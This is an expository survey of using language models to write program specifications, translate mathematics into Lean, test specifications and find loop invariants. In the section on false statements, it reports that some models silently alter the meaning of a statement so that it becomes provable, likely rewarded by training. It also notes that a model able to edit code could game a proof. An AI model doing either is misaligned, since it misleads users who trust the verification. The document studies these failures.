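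Wang and colleagues classified 74 of the 185 specifications that passed on wrong programs as weak and 111 as misled. Suppose a program should divide a by b, but its code is `q := 0; r := a`. A weak specification would be a = q·b + r, which is true of division but also of this program. A misled one would be q = 0 and r = a, which describes the bug as the intended behavior. GPT-5.5 had the fewest specifications pass on wrong programs, and 27 of its 33 were misled.

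Most specifications for wrong programs failed verification, but often for a bad reason, such as an error in the specification itself. Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a specification that the researchers classified as correct: 24.6% with GPT-5.4-mini, 26.0% with GPT-5.5 and 24.3% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures may be somewhat low. The researchers classified specifications by running tests, which left 303 of GPT-5.5's 727 well-formed specifications unclassified, and some of those may have been correct. The models might also have done better with extended reasoning, which the researchers had turned off.

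The results for the 500 correct programs show why a high pass rate is a bad target. Across the three learned models, 22.7% of specifications passed when the model was given only the code, 18.5% when it was also given the requirement, and 9.3% when it was given the requirement and only the first line of the function. Leaving out the requirement made a pass more likely. In one problem, a "rhombus of order n" starts as a single cell and grows by a ring of neighbouring cells at each step, and the program must return the number of cells. The code returned 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote the postcondition that the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1, and the proof was immediate. Given the requirement as well, it defined the number step by step, as the description does, and the solver could not prove that the two definitions agree. The second specification is a much better test of whether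 the program is right, because the first only repeats what the code does.

Even so, a pass was some evidence that a program was correct. With GPT-5.5's specifications, 25.2% of the correct programs passed, compared with 3.7% of the wrong ones. With GPT-5.4-mini's, 14.6% and 9.2% passed, so a pass meant very little. A failure means little with any of these models, because most correct programs failed too. Reasoning in plain English worked better for simply guessing whether a program is correct. In a smaller sample, GPT-5.5 recognized 87.5% of the correct programs and accepted 6.4% of the wrong ones when using HoarePrompt, a method that describes the program's state in words at each step. But these answers are only predictions, and as with predictions about halting, nobody can tell which ones are wrong.

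Wang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of having the learned model work out the precondition and postcondition before it saw the code, but on its own this made almost no difference. Adding rounds of repair, in which the model saw the verifier's messages, raised the share of wrong programs that had a correct specification from 25.0% to 29.5%. GPT-5.5's share peaked after the first round and then fell. A failed proof is a reason to repair the specification only if the code is right, and the model did not have that information.

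### Rules that nobody wrote down

Reading the code can also improve a specification, because code often follows rules that no document mentions. Suppose nine functions in a banking program check that the caller owns an account before changing it, and a tenth does not. A learned model can read all ten, propose the check as a rule and report the tenth as a likely bug. A rule drawn from a single wrong program could repeat that program's bug, but this one comes from the other nine functions. Somebody still has to confirm the rule, since the tenth function may be an administrator's tool meant to work on any account, but confirming a proposed rule usually takes much less effort than thinking of it.

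Some properties need hardly any writing. "The program never crashes" means much the same for every program in a given language: it never divides by zero, never reads past the end of an array, and so on. A tool can generate these conditions from the code alone, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. But they are far from a full specification. For example, the division program `q := 0; r := a` never crashes, but it doesn't divide correctly in general.

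### False statements made true

Translation into formal language has been studied more in mathematics than in programming. Mathematicians have documented that a learned model may silently correct mistakes in the text it translates, and the same translation error could affect program specifications.

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) took 12,784 correct steps from solutions to mathematical problems and made a false version of each by changing a detail. Eight learned models translated both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover then tried to prove or refute each translation. If it proved the translation of a false step, the translation had changed the meaning.

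This happened often with the four models trained specifically to translate into Lean. In one example, the step concerned a number x with 3ˣ = 5, and the researchers had made the step false by changing a 45 to 51. A model called Kimina had correctly declared x to be a real number when translating the original step, but it declared x to be a natural number when translating the false version. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so anything follows from that assumption. This is the same error as writing a precondition that no input satisfies.

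On the three harder of the four problem sets, Goedel, the specialized model that was best at translating true steps, was also the most likely to turn false steps into provable statements. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is because training rewards statements that Lean can prove. The four general-purpose models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made this error significantly less often. The method detects only translations that change whether a step is true, so it gives a lower limit on how often translations are unfaithful.

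In software, a silent repair may be what the user wants, or it may hide a contradiction the user needs to know about. If the requirements state that every order ships within two days and also that some orders wait a week for approval, someone has to decide which rule gives way, and a learned model that silently resolves the conflict makes that decision for the user.

Repairing a proof, by contrast, doesn't harm verification. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x ≥ −1, with a proof that used the wrong factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a Lean proof that used the right one, (x − 1)²(x + 1). They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate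 in the written paper uses four extra derivatives where the Lean version uses five. A mathematician who wants to know whether the written argument is correct has reason to object, because the Lean proof doesn't check that argument. But the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, and someone verifying a program needs only a valid proof of the right statement.

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured how often translations of 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean were faithful to the originals. In its main experiment, a learned model with access to Lean and other tools produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements. Two other learned models, acting as judges, both considered the translation faithful for only 57.7%. Lean's feedback increased the number of translations that compiled, but nearly half of that increase came from translations the judges rejected.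 Lean's error messages help a model correct grammar and types, but the model can also get rid of an error by changing the statement's meaning.

The 57.7% is probably too low. A comparison with human readers showed that the judges rejected some faithful translations but rarely accepted unfaithful ones. Newer learned models do much better. As the judge, GPT-5.2 accepted translations from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 for 83% of the statements each, against 21% for its own translations in a single attempt. A review of 54 rejected translations from the two newer models classed only 4 as translation errors. For statements of this kind, the best learned models now seem to be right most of the time, and an older model is no longer a good enough judge of their work.

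That success may not carry over to long texts. Bastounis and colleagues report that Meta announced in 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Lean users who examined the result disputed the claim. For one book, Meta's paper counted 56% of the target statements as formalized, but one reader, Jack McCarthy, could not find any without a fatal error. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful mainly by asking other learned models.

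### Ambiguity and the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that the difficulty is fundamental. They prove a theorem and summarize it as showing that faithful translation of mathematical text is "harder than any computational problem", including the halting problem.

Their example is a textbook that defines n as the least natural number for which p(n, x₁, ..., xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ, where p is a particular polynomial with whole-number coefficients. The book then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation has a solution for every n, no number fits the definition, so r doesn't exist either. In that case, they argue, a faithful translator must decline to translate even this trivial-looking remark.

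To do so every time, the translator would have to determine whether n exists. The result that settled Hilbert's tenth problem gives a way to turn any program into a polynomial so that the equation has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. Nine unknowns are enough. The least n without a solution then exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. So a translator that could always determine whether n exists could tell whether any given program stops on all inputs. That is a Π2 question, and even an oracle for the halting problem cannot answer all Π2 questions. Adding more alternations of "there is" and "for every" to the definition of n extends the proof to every level of the hierarchy.

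Generating translations until Lean accepts one doesn't help. If p = x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation p = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so the textbook's n doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the remark as a theorem.

The theorem is correct, but it gives little reason to prefer human translators. The textbook's reader faces the same question about n, as did its author, and nobody has shown that people do better than algorithms here, or on halting. The theorem also applies only to a translator that must always either translate or refuse. It doesn't cover one that may also answer "I can't tell whether this number exists", as a careful human editor would.

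The translator can also translate the remark without answering the question, by writing "if n is the least number with this property and r = 1/(n + 1), then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1". Specifications routinely include such conditions. For example, "divide a by b" is meaningless when b is 0, so a specification can require b ≥ 1 without predicting which values b will take. Bastounis and colleagues could reply that the textbook asserts that n exists rather than merely supposing it. In that case, the translator can add "such an n exists" as a further claim to prove, although proving it may be impossible. Both translations leave the undecidable question to the proof, where it would have been anyway. The choice between them depends on what the author meant, and solving the equation would not settle that.

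Most ambiguity in software requirements is about what people want. For example, "Sort the customers by name" doesn't specify how to order two customers with the same name, or whether "de Moura" belongs under D or M. These questions aren't mathematically hard, but no computation can answer them because the requirement leaves the choice open. A learned model can identify them and predict what most people would want, but if the answer matters, a person has to supply it.

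### Requirements that the language cannot express

Sometimes everyone agrees on what a program should do, but the particular formal language cannot express it. Prasetya and colleagues give the example of a program whose input must be a string of properly nested brackets, such as (())(). Predicate logic with "for every" and "there is" over positions in the string cannot state this condition. The usual remedy is to let the specification define functions. Here, a function can read the string from left to right, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. The brackets are properly nested if the count never falls below 0 and ends at 0. A language with recursive functions can express this, and so can arithmetic with multiplication, using Gödel's encoding of sequences.

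Other requirements do not fit into a precondition and postcondition at all, however rich the language is. Suppose that a program reads a secret h, which is 0 or 1, and publishes a result, and we want the result to reveal nothing about h. Consider three programs:

```
A:  result := 0
B:  result := 1
C:  result := h
```

Programs A and B reveal nothing, so the specification must accept both. Accepting A means allowing the result 0 when h is 0, and accepting B means allowing the result 1 when h is 1. C does only these two things, so the specification also accepts C, even though C reveals the secret. A precondition and postcondition apply to each run separately, but secrecy is a relation between runs, since changing h must not change the result. Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties. A common solution is to verify two copies of the program side by side, with different secrets,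 and require that their results agree. The same verifier can do this, but whoever writes the specification has to realize that two copies are needed.

Requirements that something remain possible cause a similar problem. Suppose a payment program must always let the user cancel before the money is sent. A specification that only states what must be true of every run cannot require this. If a developer removes the cancel button, every remaining run was also possible in the original program, so a specification that accepted the original accepts the new program too. Branching-time logics are specification languages that can describe the choices open at each moment, so they can state the requirement directly.

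Finally, a formula can refer only to what the formal model contains. If the formal model has no clock, the specification cannot include a one-second limit on response time. "The error messages should be easy to understand" has no counterpart in any verifier. A learned model asked to formalize a requirement like that can report that the language cannot express it, or it can write a formula with a different meaning, such as that every error message has fewer than 20 words. That formula will compile, and a prover may well prove that the code satisfies it.

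## Testing whether a specification says what was meant

No proof can compare a specification with what someone meant, but tools can compare it with the program, a list of known answers, or another specification. They can also check whether the specification makes sense on its own. Each check catches some errors and misses others, and most take a computer seconds or minutes. Reading the specification takes a person longer, and readers overlook errors that the tools find.

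Papers on these checks use "sound" and "complete" in opposite senses. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares a specification with a reference specification that somebody has already accepted as right, and calls the specification sound if it accepts nothing that the reference rejects. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a specification with a program, and calls the specification sound if it accepts everything the program does. So "sound" means "not too weak" in *VerusEval* and "not too strong" in *SpecRL*, and "complete" means the reverse in each.

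### Checks that need no outside answer

The easiest check is whether the specification has a postcondition. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) collected 14,936 specifications of Java methods that a verifier had accepted along with the code. Learned models and two older tools had written the specifications, and 22.7% of them had no postcondition.

The next check is whether the specification is trivial. A solver tries to prove that no input satisfies the precondition, or that every output satisfies the postcondition. If either proof succeeds, the specification is worthless. *VerusEval* applied this check to 7,081 specifications that learned models had written and Verus had accepted, and flagged 104.

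One concrete input that meets the precondition shows that it can be satisfied. For division, a = 17 and b = 5 is enough. A solver's failure to find a contradiction doesn't show this, because the solver may have missed one.

Contradictory preconditions can make a tool look much better than it is. Houdini, one of the older tools, starts with a large set of candidate conditions and deletes those the verifier refutes. A verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory ones remain. On one set of 120 methods, Misu and colleagues found that Houdini's specifications passed verification 94.2% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the best learned model. But in 90.7% of Houdini's accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input the researchers tried.

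These checks don't need anyone to supply an answer, but they miss any error that leaves the specification with some content. For example, the division postcondition still passes if "r < b" is left out.

### Examples with known answers

A specification should accept right outputs, reject wrong ones, and exclude invalid inputs. Testing it with examples of each kind exposes different errors, as the division program shows.

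| Example | The specification should | Errors it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 divided by 1 is 7 remainder 0 | accept it | b ≥ 2 in the precondition, or 0 < r in the postcondition |
| 17 divided by 5 is 2 remainder 7 | reject it | "r < b" is missing |
| 17 divided by 0 | exclude the input | b ≥ 0 instead of b ≥ 1 in the precondition |

Testing a specification against examples requires a person or a trusted program to supply the right answers. For the 762 tasks in *VerusEval*, a reference program produced the right outputs, and a reference specification confirmed that the other outputs were wrong. The resulting 11,641 examples exposed errors in 23.6% of the 7,081 accepted specifications.

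To find out what the examples missed, the team took specifications provably equivalent to the reference and changed one condition in each, in a known direction.

| Error introduced | Specifications changed | Errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strong | 394 | 391 |
| Precondition too weak | 62 | 46 |
| Postcondition too weak | 415 | 334 |
| Postcondition too strong | 72 | 0 |

The zero in the last row follows from the design. The team kept a changed specification only if Verus could still prove the program correct, so the program's own outputs always met the added condition. The right answers in the examples also came from running a program. An example can expose a postcondition that is too strong only if its right answer differs from the program's output, and only someone who knows the requirement can supply such an answer.

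Other errors escaped because the examples broke two rules at once. In one task, the team deleted the condition N > 0 from the precondition. Every invalid input in the examples also broke the rule that the array must have length N, so the specification still excluded them all. In the same way, 9 remainder 9 is a poor wrong answer for 17 divided by 5, because it violates both the equation and r < b. Three better ones each break a single rule:

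- 3 remainder 1 breaks only a = q·b + r.
- 4 remainder −3 breaks only 0 ≤ r.
- 2 remainder 7 breaks only r < b.

A verifier can use a single correct output to check that a specification rules out every wrong output for the same input, without needing a list of them. In a January 2026 study of 110 Dafny programs, *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues used tests that call a method and assert what it returns. Instead of running these tests, Dafny tries to prove each assertion from the method's specification alone, ignoring its code. A test asserting that 17 divided by 5 gives 3 remainder 2 will therefore fail if the specification allows any other answer for those inputs. Dafny sometimes needs a hint to prove such an assertion.

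Such assertions don't expose a postcondition that is too strong, so the study also used assertions that should fail. One program searches an array for a value and returns a position where the value occurs, or −1. In the array [3, 2, 1, 3], the value 3 occurs at positions 0 and 3, and the description allows either answer. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that required the first occurrence. The code satisfied this postcondition, so the proof succeeded. But Dafny could then also prove the assertion that the answer is 0, which should have failed.

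When Faria and colleagues compared the generated specifications with expert ones by hand, 106 of the 110 were logically equivalent. Of the other four, one had too strong a postcondition and three had too weak a precondition. Assertions that ought to fail exposed all four errors, and Claude then corrected them. However, the models had access to the ordinary tests while generating the specifications, so the same success rate should not be expected when no one has written good tests.

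### Training a model to reject wrong outputs

Examples can also serve as a training signal. Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to add a specification and invariants to a Dafny program. The model made several attempts at each program, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. An attempt scored up to 0.5 points for being readable, compiling and passing verification. If it passed verification, it could earn up to another 0.5, in proportion to how many wrong outputs the specification rejected.

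To make the wrong outputs, the team ran each program and had a learned model alter the results. One program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. For the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the altered outputs were 14, 100 and 3, and for the empty list, 99. Suppose a specification covers only non-empty lists and requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. It rejects one of the four outputs, the 3. If it covers all lists and also requires the result for a non-empty list to be in the list, it rejects three.

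Training produced modest gains for a learned model with 7 billion parameters. On 232 programs outside the training set, with eight attempts each, the share that passed verification rose from 11.21% to 16.81%. The share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 21.35% to 27.00%. The paper reports these as improvements of about 50% and 26%, which are relative to the low starting points.

The team also trained a smaller model without any reward for verification. Its specifications rejected more wrong outputs than when it was trained with the full reward, but fewer of its programs passed verification than before this training. This failure is predictable because a specification can reject wrong outputs by being so strict that it also rejects right ones.

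Scoring by examples had an advantage over scoring by a reference specification. For example, one program reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference required only that a matching item exist whenever the program answers "yes", so a program that always answers "no" would satisfy it. A model rewarded for matching or exceeding the reference got no extra reward for a stronger specification, and the one it wrote rejected 5 of 8 wrong outputs. The model trained on wrong outputs wrote a specification that rejected all 8.

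This training counts an output as wrong only because the program doesn't produce it, so if the program has a bug, the training rewards a specification that requires the bug.

### Breaking the program on purpose

Mutation testing makes small changes to a program and checks whether verification then fails. For example, if the division program's loop continues while r > b instead of r ≥ b, the program returns 1 remainder 5 for 10 divided by 5. The verifier rejects this program under the full specification but accepts it if "r < b" is left out. A changed program, or mutant, that still passes verification suggests that the specification may be too weak.

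The specification of IronFleet, a verified distributed system, did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when other researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, the verifier still accepted the system.

Mutation can find gaps in a specification that ordinary tests miss. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tested learned models on writing postconditions for 420 methods from open-source Python and Java projects. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% of the attempts held throughout the projects' own tests, but only 20.7% also rejected every mutant. For GPT-5, the figures were 48.3% and 25.5%. In a sample of 50 surviving mutants, 78% had survived because the postconditions constrained the return value too loosely.

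It is common to report the share of mutants that fail verification as a score, but the score can be hard to interpret. Misu and colleagues give the example of `changeCase`, a Java method that switches a letter between upper and lower case and returns any other character unchanged. A learned model wrote a specification with two faults:

- The postcondition is too weak. It requires only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so "a" may become "Q". For other characters, it allows any result.
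- The precondition is too strong. It allows only characters from "A" to "z" in the computer's character order, which excludes "+" and "~", although the method handles both.

On 33 mutants, the flawed specification scored 0.36 (12 mutants), an empty one 0.09 (3), and an exact one 0.94 (31).

The scores rank the specifications correctly, but their values are misleading. The empty specification rules nothing out, so it should have scored 0. It scored 0.09 because the verifier could not prove a range check in some of the mutated code, and any failed verification counts as a detection. The exact specification couldn't reach 1 because two of the mutants behave the same as the original. Removing the faulty precondition raised the flawed specification's score only from 0.36 to 0.39, and even that gain came from another failed range check. Someone who saw only the score would not know which condition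 to change, or whether to strengthen or weaken it.

The same problem appeared in a larger set of 55 specifications, where only 27% of the mutants counted as detected had violated a postcondition. The rest had caused timeouts or other verification failures. Even so, the scores matched two human readers' judgments fairly well as to which specifications were most complete.

Misu and colleagues instead use examples to give four separate scores: how often the postcondition accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones, and how often the precondition accepts valid inputs and rejects invalid ones. They gave these scores to coding agents as feedback. Judged on examples it had not seen, Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, increased its share of tasks with an adequate postcondition from 60% to 75% on one set of 120 tasks and from 25% to 41% on another. Claude Code also improved, but the share of its specifications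 that passed verification fell from 86% to 74% on the first set and from 68% to 45% on the second. A more demanding specification is harder to prove, and the agents had only ten tool calls per task.

Mutation needs no list of right answers because it uses the program itself as the standard of correctness, but this is also its main weakness. Suppose the faulty division program `q := 0; r := a` has the postcondition q = 0 and r = a. Any change that affects the result makes verification fail, so the specification gets the best possible mutation score even though it doesn't describe division. Mutation also can't show that a postcondition is too strong if the original program satisfies it.

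### Does the specification allow more than one answer?

A more rigorous check tests whether the specification allows only one output for each valid input. A short program calls the code twice with the same input, and the verifier tries to prove that the two results are equal. The verifier uses only what the specification guarantees about each call, so the proof can succeed only if the specification allows only one result. In symbols, if Q(x, y) means that y is an acceptable output for x, the verifier must prove that for every valid input x, Q(x, y) and Q(x, y′) together imply y = y′. The division postcondition passes this check because it uniquely determines q and r.

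If this proof fails, the specification may still allow only one output, because the solver may just need help. Silva and colleagues therefore require positive evidence to call a specification either weak or strong. A specification is weak if two programs that verify against it give different outputs for the same valid input, and the evidence is the second program and that input. It is strong if every valid input has exactly one acceptable output. "Determinate" would be clearer, since "strong" here does not mean too strong.

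One of their examples, `AddMinimumRungs`, computes how many rungs must be added to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its postcondition requires only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 also verifies. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462. This specification had been labelled strong in an existing benchmark.

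This evidence is a certificate, so it doesn't matter who finds it. The team's tool certified 3,570 of 3,910 Dafny methods automatically, usually in under a minute each. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 wrote certificates for 336 of the rest, for about $90 in total, and a checker accepted all of them. Overall, 587 specifications were determinate and 3,323 were weak.

*SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test while an agent is still writing specifications for C programs. If the verifier can't prove that two calls return the same value, the agent receives the failed proof and any counterexample, and can use them to strengthen the postcondition.

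A determinate specification can still describe the wrong function. The postcondition q = 0 and r = a allows exactly one output for every input, and it is wrong whenever a ≥ b. In a benchmark with human labels, Silva and colleagues found a specification that also allowed only one output, but not the one the task description called for.

Some good specifications are also not determinate, meaning that they allow more than one output for the same input. When a value occurs twice in an array, a search may be free to return either position. For the list [1, 4, 4, 6], the binary search specification in Faria and colleagues' study rightly accepts either 1 or 2 as the position of the value 4. Requiring one particular position would reject correct programs, and might rule out a faster one.

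So a person has to decide whether the specification was meant to allow more than one output. The certificate makes this much easier because it shows two outputs for the same input. A page of formulas describing ladders is hard to check at a glance, but it is easy to see that 0 is the wrong number of extra rungs for a ladder whose only rung is at height 463.

### Errors that pass every automatic check

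Suppose a customer wants division rounded to the nearest whole number, so that 18 divided by 5 gives 4. A developer, or a learned model, assumes the result should be rounded down, and writes the code, tests and specification accordingly. The specification is satisfiable and determinate, passes every test, and rejects every mutant that gives a different answer. All the checks succeed because they compare the specification with code and tests that contain the same mistake.

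Adding a reference specification helps only if the reference is right. *VerusEval* tried to prove each of the 7,081 specifications equivalent to its reference, and flagged 3,765 for which at least part of the proof failed. These included nearly all the specifications that had failed on examples. But a failed proof does not confirm that a specification differs from its reference, and 2,083 of the flagged specifications had no other evidence of an error.

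Some of the references were faulty. The team flagged 61 of the 762 as suspicious, and reviewers found probable defects in 36 of those. One reference, for a program that finds the smallest number in an array, did not require the result to be in the array. All 11 accepted specifications for this task, written by five learned models, did require it. After the team added this condition, 10 of the 11 were provably equivalent to the reference.

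Agreement between several learned models is therefore worth investigating, but it does not prove them right, because models trained on similar text may all misinterpret "divide" in the same way.

### How well people read specifications

Only someone who knows what the customer wants can catch the rounding mistake, either by reading the specification or by noticing that a test gives 3 for 18 divided by 5. There is little evidence on how reliably people do this.

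Human annotators judged whether each specification in a set of 218 Dafny methods captured its task. Silva and colleagues showed that 51 of the specifications allowed more than one output for some input, and the annotators had approved 19 of those. Some of the 19 approvals may have been right, because a task can have several good answers. But the methods were short and the annotators were looking for this kind of problem, so reading alone is probably not enough to check a specification.

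Two readers may agree more on narrow questions than on broad ones. Misu and colleagues had two doctoral students, each with seven years of Java experience, independently rate 100 specifications. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.93 on how much each specification left out and 0.75 on whether it was adequate overall. They could still have been wrong, since two people can overlook the same thing.

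### What to do with one hour

A reviewer with one hour can combine these checks. A learned model can write the test code, the mutants and the two-call program, but the expected answers should come from the reviewer or the customer.

1. **Ten minutes: write down answers.** Before looking at the code or the specification, work out the right output for about five inputs from the requirement alone. Include boundary cases, such as 0 divided by 5, and cases that would separate two readings of the requirement, such as 18 divided by 5. Note where more than one answer would be acceptable.
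2. **Five minutes: look for empty conditions.** Check that there is a postcondition, that it rejects at least one output, and that all five inputs satisfy the precondition.
3. **Fifteen minutes: run the examples.** Turn the answers into assertions that the verifier must prove from the specification alone. Add wrong outputs and invalid inputs that each break only one rule. Where several answers are acceptable, add an assertion that allows only one of them, and check that its proof fails.
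4. **Ten minutes: look at the alternatives.** Run the two-call check and the mutants while doing the previous step. For each mutant that survives, find an input on which it differs from the original program, and decide whether both outputs are acceptable. If no such input turns up, move on, because the mutant may behave exactly like the original.
5. **Twenty minutes: read.** Put each condition into plain words, including the definitions it relies on, and find the sentence in the requirement that it comes from. Start with the preconditions, because the program may do anything on the inputs they exclude. Then go through the requirement in the other direction and mark every sentence that no condition covers. Take those sentences, and any case where the right answer was unclear, back to whoever asked for the program.

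## Finding loop invariants

A person has to confirm that a specification matches what people want, but a solver can check a loop invariant, no matter who or what proposed it. The hard part is finding an invariant that passes. One that does may be clumsy or hard to read, but this doesn't weaken the proof.

### Guess and check

Most tools that use learned models search for invariants by guess and check:

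1. The learned model proposes a candidate.
2. A solver tests the start, preservation and exit conditions.
3. If all three are valid, the program is partially correct and the search ends.
4. If one fails, the solver may return a counterexample, which is a set of values that makes the condition false. The learned model uses it to make another guess.

Suppose the first guess for the division program is q·b ≤ a, which is true throughout the run. The start condition holds because 0 ≤ a. Preservation fails, and the solver might return the counterexample a = 17, b = 5, q = 3 and r = 5. Here q·b is 15, but the next pass raises it to 20, which exceeds a. The program never reaches this state, because r is 2 when q is 3. The guess allows the state only because it doesn't constrain r.

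The second guess therefore adds a = q·b + r. Now r ≥ b implies a ≥ (q + 1)·b, so preservation holds. The exit condition holds too, because the two statements imply r ≥ 0 and the loop stops only when r < b. This invariant is equivalent to a = q·b + r and r ≥ 0.

How to use a counterexample depends on which condition failed.

| Failed condition | What the counterexample is | What to change |
|---|---|---|
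| Start | A state in which the loop can begin but the guess is false | Weaken the guess |
| Preservation | A state that satisfies the guess, although the state after the next pass does not | Weaken the guess if the program can reach the state; otherwise strengthen it |
| Exit | A state that satisfies the guess and ends the loop with a wrong result | Strengthen the guess, unless the program can reach the state, in which case the program is wrong |

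No algorithm can always determine whether a program reaches a given state, so after a preservation failure the search may have to try both changes.

A wrong guess only wastes time, because the verifier must prove the invariant as well as use it. The verifier rejects even 0 = 1, which implies everything, because it does not hold when the loop starts. This protection requires the learned model to supply only formulas. If the model could also change the code or the postcondition, it could make the proof easy by changing what is being proved. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) rejects any proposed invariant that would alter a variable, such as `a += 1`. In *Learning from Mutants* (King and Koutavas, 2026), the learned model returns a list of formulas, and a separate program inserts them at the loops.

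### Filtering a pool of guesses

A learned model often proposes several candidate invariants, only some of which are right. Houdini, an older tool, deletes candidates until the remaining ones can all hold jointly. It works much better on invariants than on preconditions, where it kept contradictory candidates because nothing refuted them. An invariant must be true when the loop starts, and contradictory candidates cannot all meet that condition.

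For the division program, take the candidates a = q·b + r, r ≥ 0, q = 0 and r < a.

1. **Start.** The loop begins with q = 0 and r = a. The first three candidates are true, but r < a becomes a < a, so Houdini deletes it.
2. **Preservation.** Assume that the three remaining candidates hold and that r ≥ b. After the next pass, a = q·b + r and r ≥ 0 are still true, but q is 1, so Houdini deletes q = 0.
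3. **Preservation again.** With only a = q·b + r and r ≥ 0 as assumptions, both are still true after the next pass.
4. **Exit.** The two survivors and r < b imply the postcondition, so the proof succeeds.

The third step is necessary because each deletion removes an assumption that other candidates may have depended on. If the pool had also contained q ≤ 1, that candidate would have survived the second step, since assuming q = 0 guarantees that the next value of q is 1. Once q = 0 is deleted, q can go from 1 to 2, so Houdini deletes q ≤ 1 in the next round.

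If the original pool lacks a = q·b + r, Houdini deletes q = 0 and r < a as before, leaving only r ≥ 0. The exit condition then fails. For a = 17 and b = 5, the values q = 0 and r = 0 satisfy r ≥ 0 and r < b, but 0·5 + 0 is not 17. The verifier reports that it could not prove the program correct. It has missed a proof, since the program is correct, but it has not accepted anything false.

If some of the candidates together form an inductive invariant, Houdini keeps all of them, whatever else is in the pool, provided the solver can settle every check. Each preservation check assumes every candidate still in the pool, including this whole group, so each member of the group passes. A tool can therefore combine guesses from many failed attempts, or from several learned models, and may find a proof that no single attempt contained. But Houdini can't repair a candidate. It deletes r ≥ 1, which is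 false at the start when a = 0, and doesn't try r ≥ 0 instead.

### From Code2Inv to Loopy

Code2Inv, from 2018, was an early system that learned to propose invariants. It used reinforcement learning to train a neural network that reads a program as a graph. Its 133 test programs became a standard benchmark. Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues reran Code2Inv in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026), and it solved 110 of them. Their own system, which uses a large language model, solved all 133.

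Loopy combined a large language model with Houdini and a repair step. *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (2023) compared it with Ultimate, a verifier that finds invariants without a learned model. Ultimate solved 430 of the 469 programs and Loopy solved 398. But Loopy solved 31 that Ultimate missed, so the two together solved 461.

One of those 31 has two variables, i and k, which both start at 0. While i is below 1,000,000, each pass adds a number between 1 and 999,999 to i and adds 1 to k. The program must end with k ≤ 1,000,000. This bound holds throughout the run, but on its own it fails preservation because it allows a state with k = 1,000,000 and i = 0, from which the next pass would raise k to 1,000,001. Loopy also proposed k ≤ i, which is preserved because each pass increases i by at least as much as k. Since i is below 1,000,000 when a pass begins, k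 must be too, and adding 1 cannot take it over the limit.

### Calling the learned model last

Many loops don't need a learned model. VerIbmc, the system that Pirzada and colleagues built for C programs, calls one only after methods that take less compute have failed. It first runs the verifier ESBMC on the program as it stands. If the result is unknown, it generates every simple comparison between two variables, or between a variable and a constant from the code, and keeps those that ESBMC can prove inductive. If these don't complete the proof, it shows them to a learned model and asks for more.

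The team tested five models with openly available weights on 499 problems, using four search strategies with each. The table counts a problem as solved if at least one combination of model and strategy solved it.

| What solved the problem | Problems |
|---|---|
| ESBMC alone | 114 |
| Simple comparisons | 75 |
| At least one guess from a learned model | 248 |
| Nothing within ten minutes | 62 |

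In one example, x starts at 1 and y at an unknown value. While x ≤ 10, each pass sets y to 10 − x and then adds 1 to x. The program must end with y < 10. The simple comparisons yield x ≥ 1 and x ≥ 0, which aren't enough to prove this. A learned model might then propose "y = 0, and either x = 1 or x + y = 11". ESBMC rejects the whole proposal because y can start at any value. VerIbmc splits it at the "and", discards y = 0 and keeps "either x = 1 or x + y = 11". When the loop ends, x is at least 11, so x + y = 11 must hold and y is at most 0. No simple comparison could have replaced this guess, because it contains both a sum and an "or".

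The best combination, with GPT-OSS-120B, solved 431 problems, though 14 of those proofs rely on the false assumption that C's integers can grow without limit. Without the simple comparisons and the filtering of guesses, GPT-OSS-120B still solved 428. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, solved 307 without them and 342 with them. The symbolic methods mostly help weak models, although they also save the cost of calling a strong one. The test programs are public, so some of the invariants may have been in the models' training data.

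Of the problems that a learned model solved, 65.1% needed only one round, and 88% needed at most ten. Adding ESBMC's counterexamples to the prompt did not improve the results and often made them worse, especially with small models. The prompt only needed a list of the statements that ESBMC had already proved or refuted.

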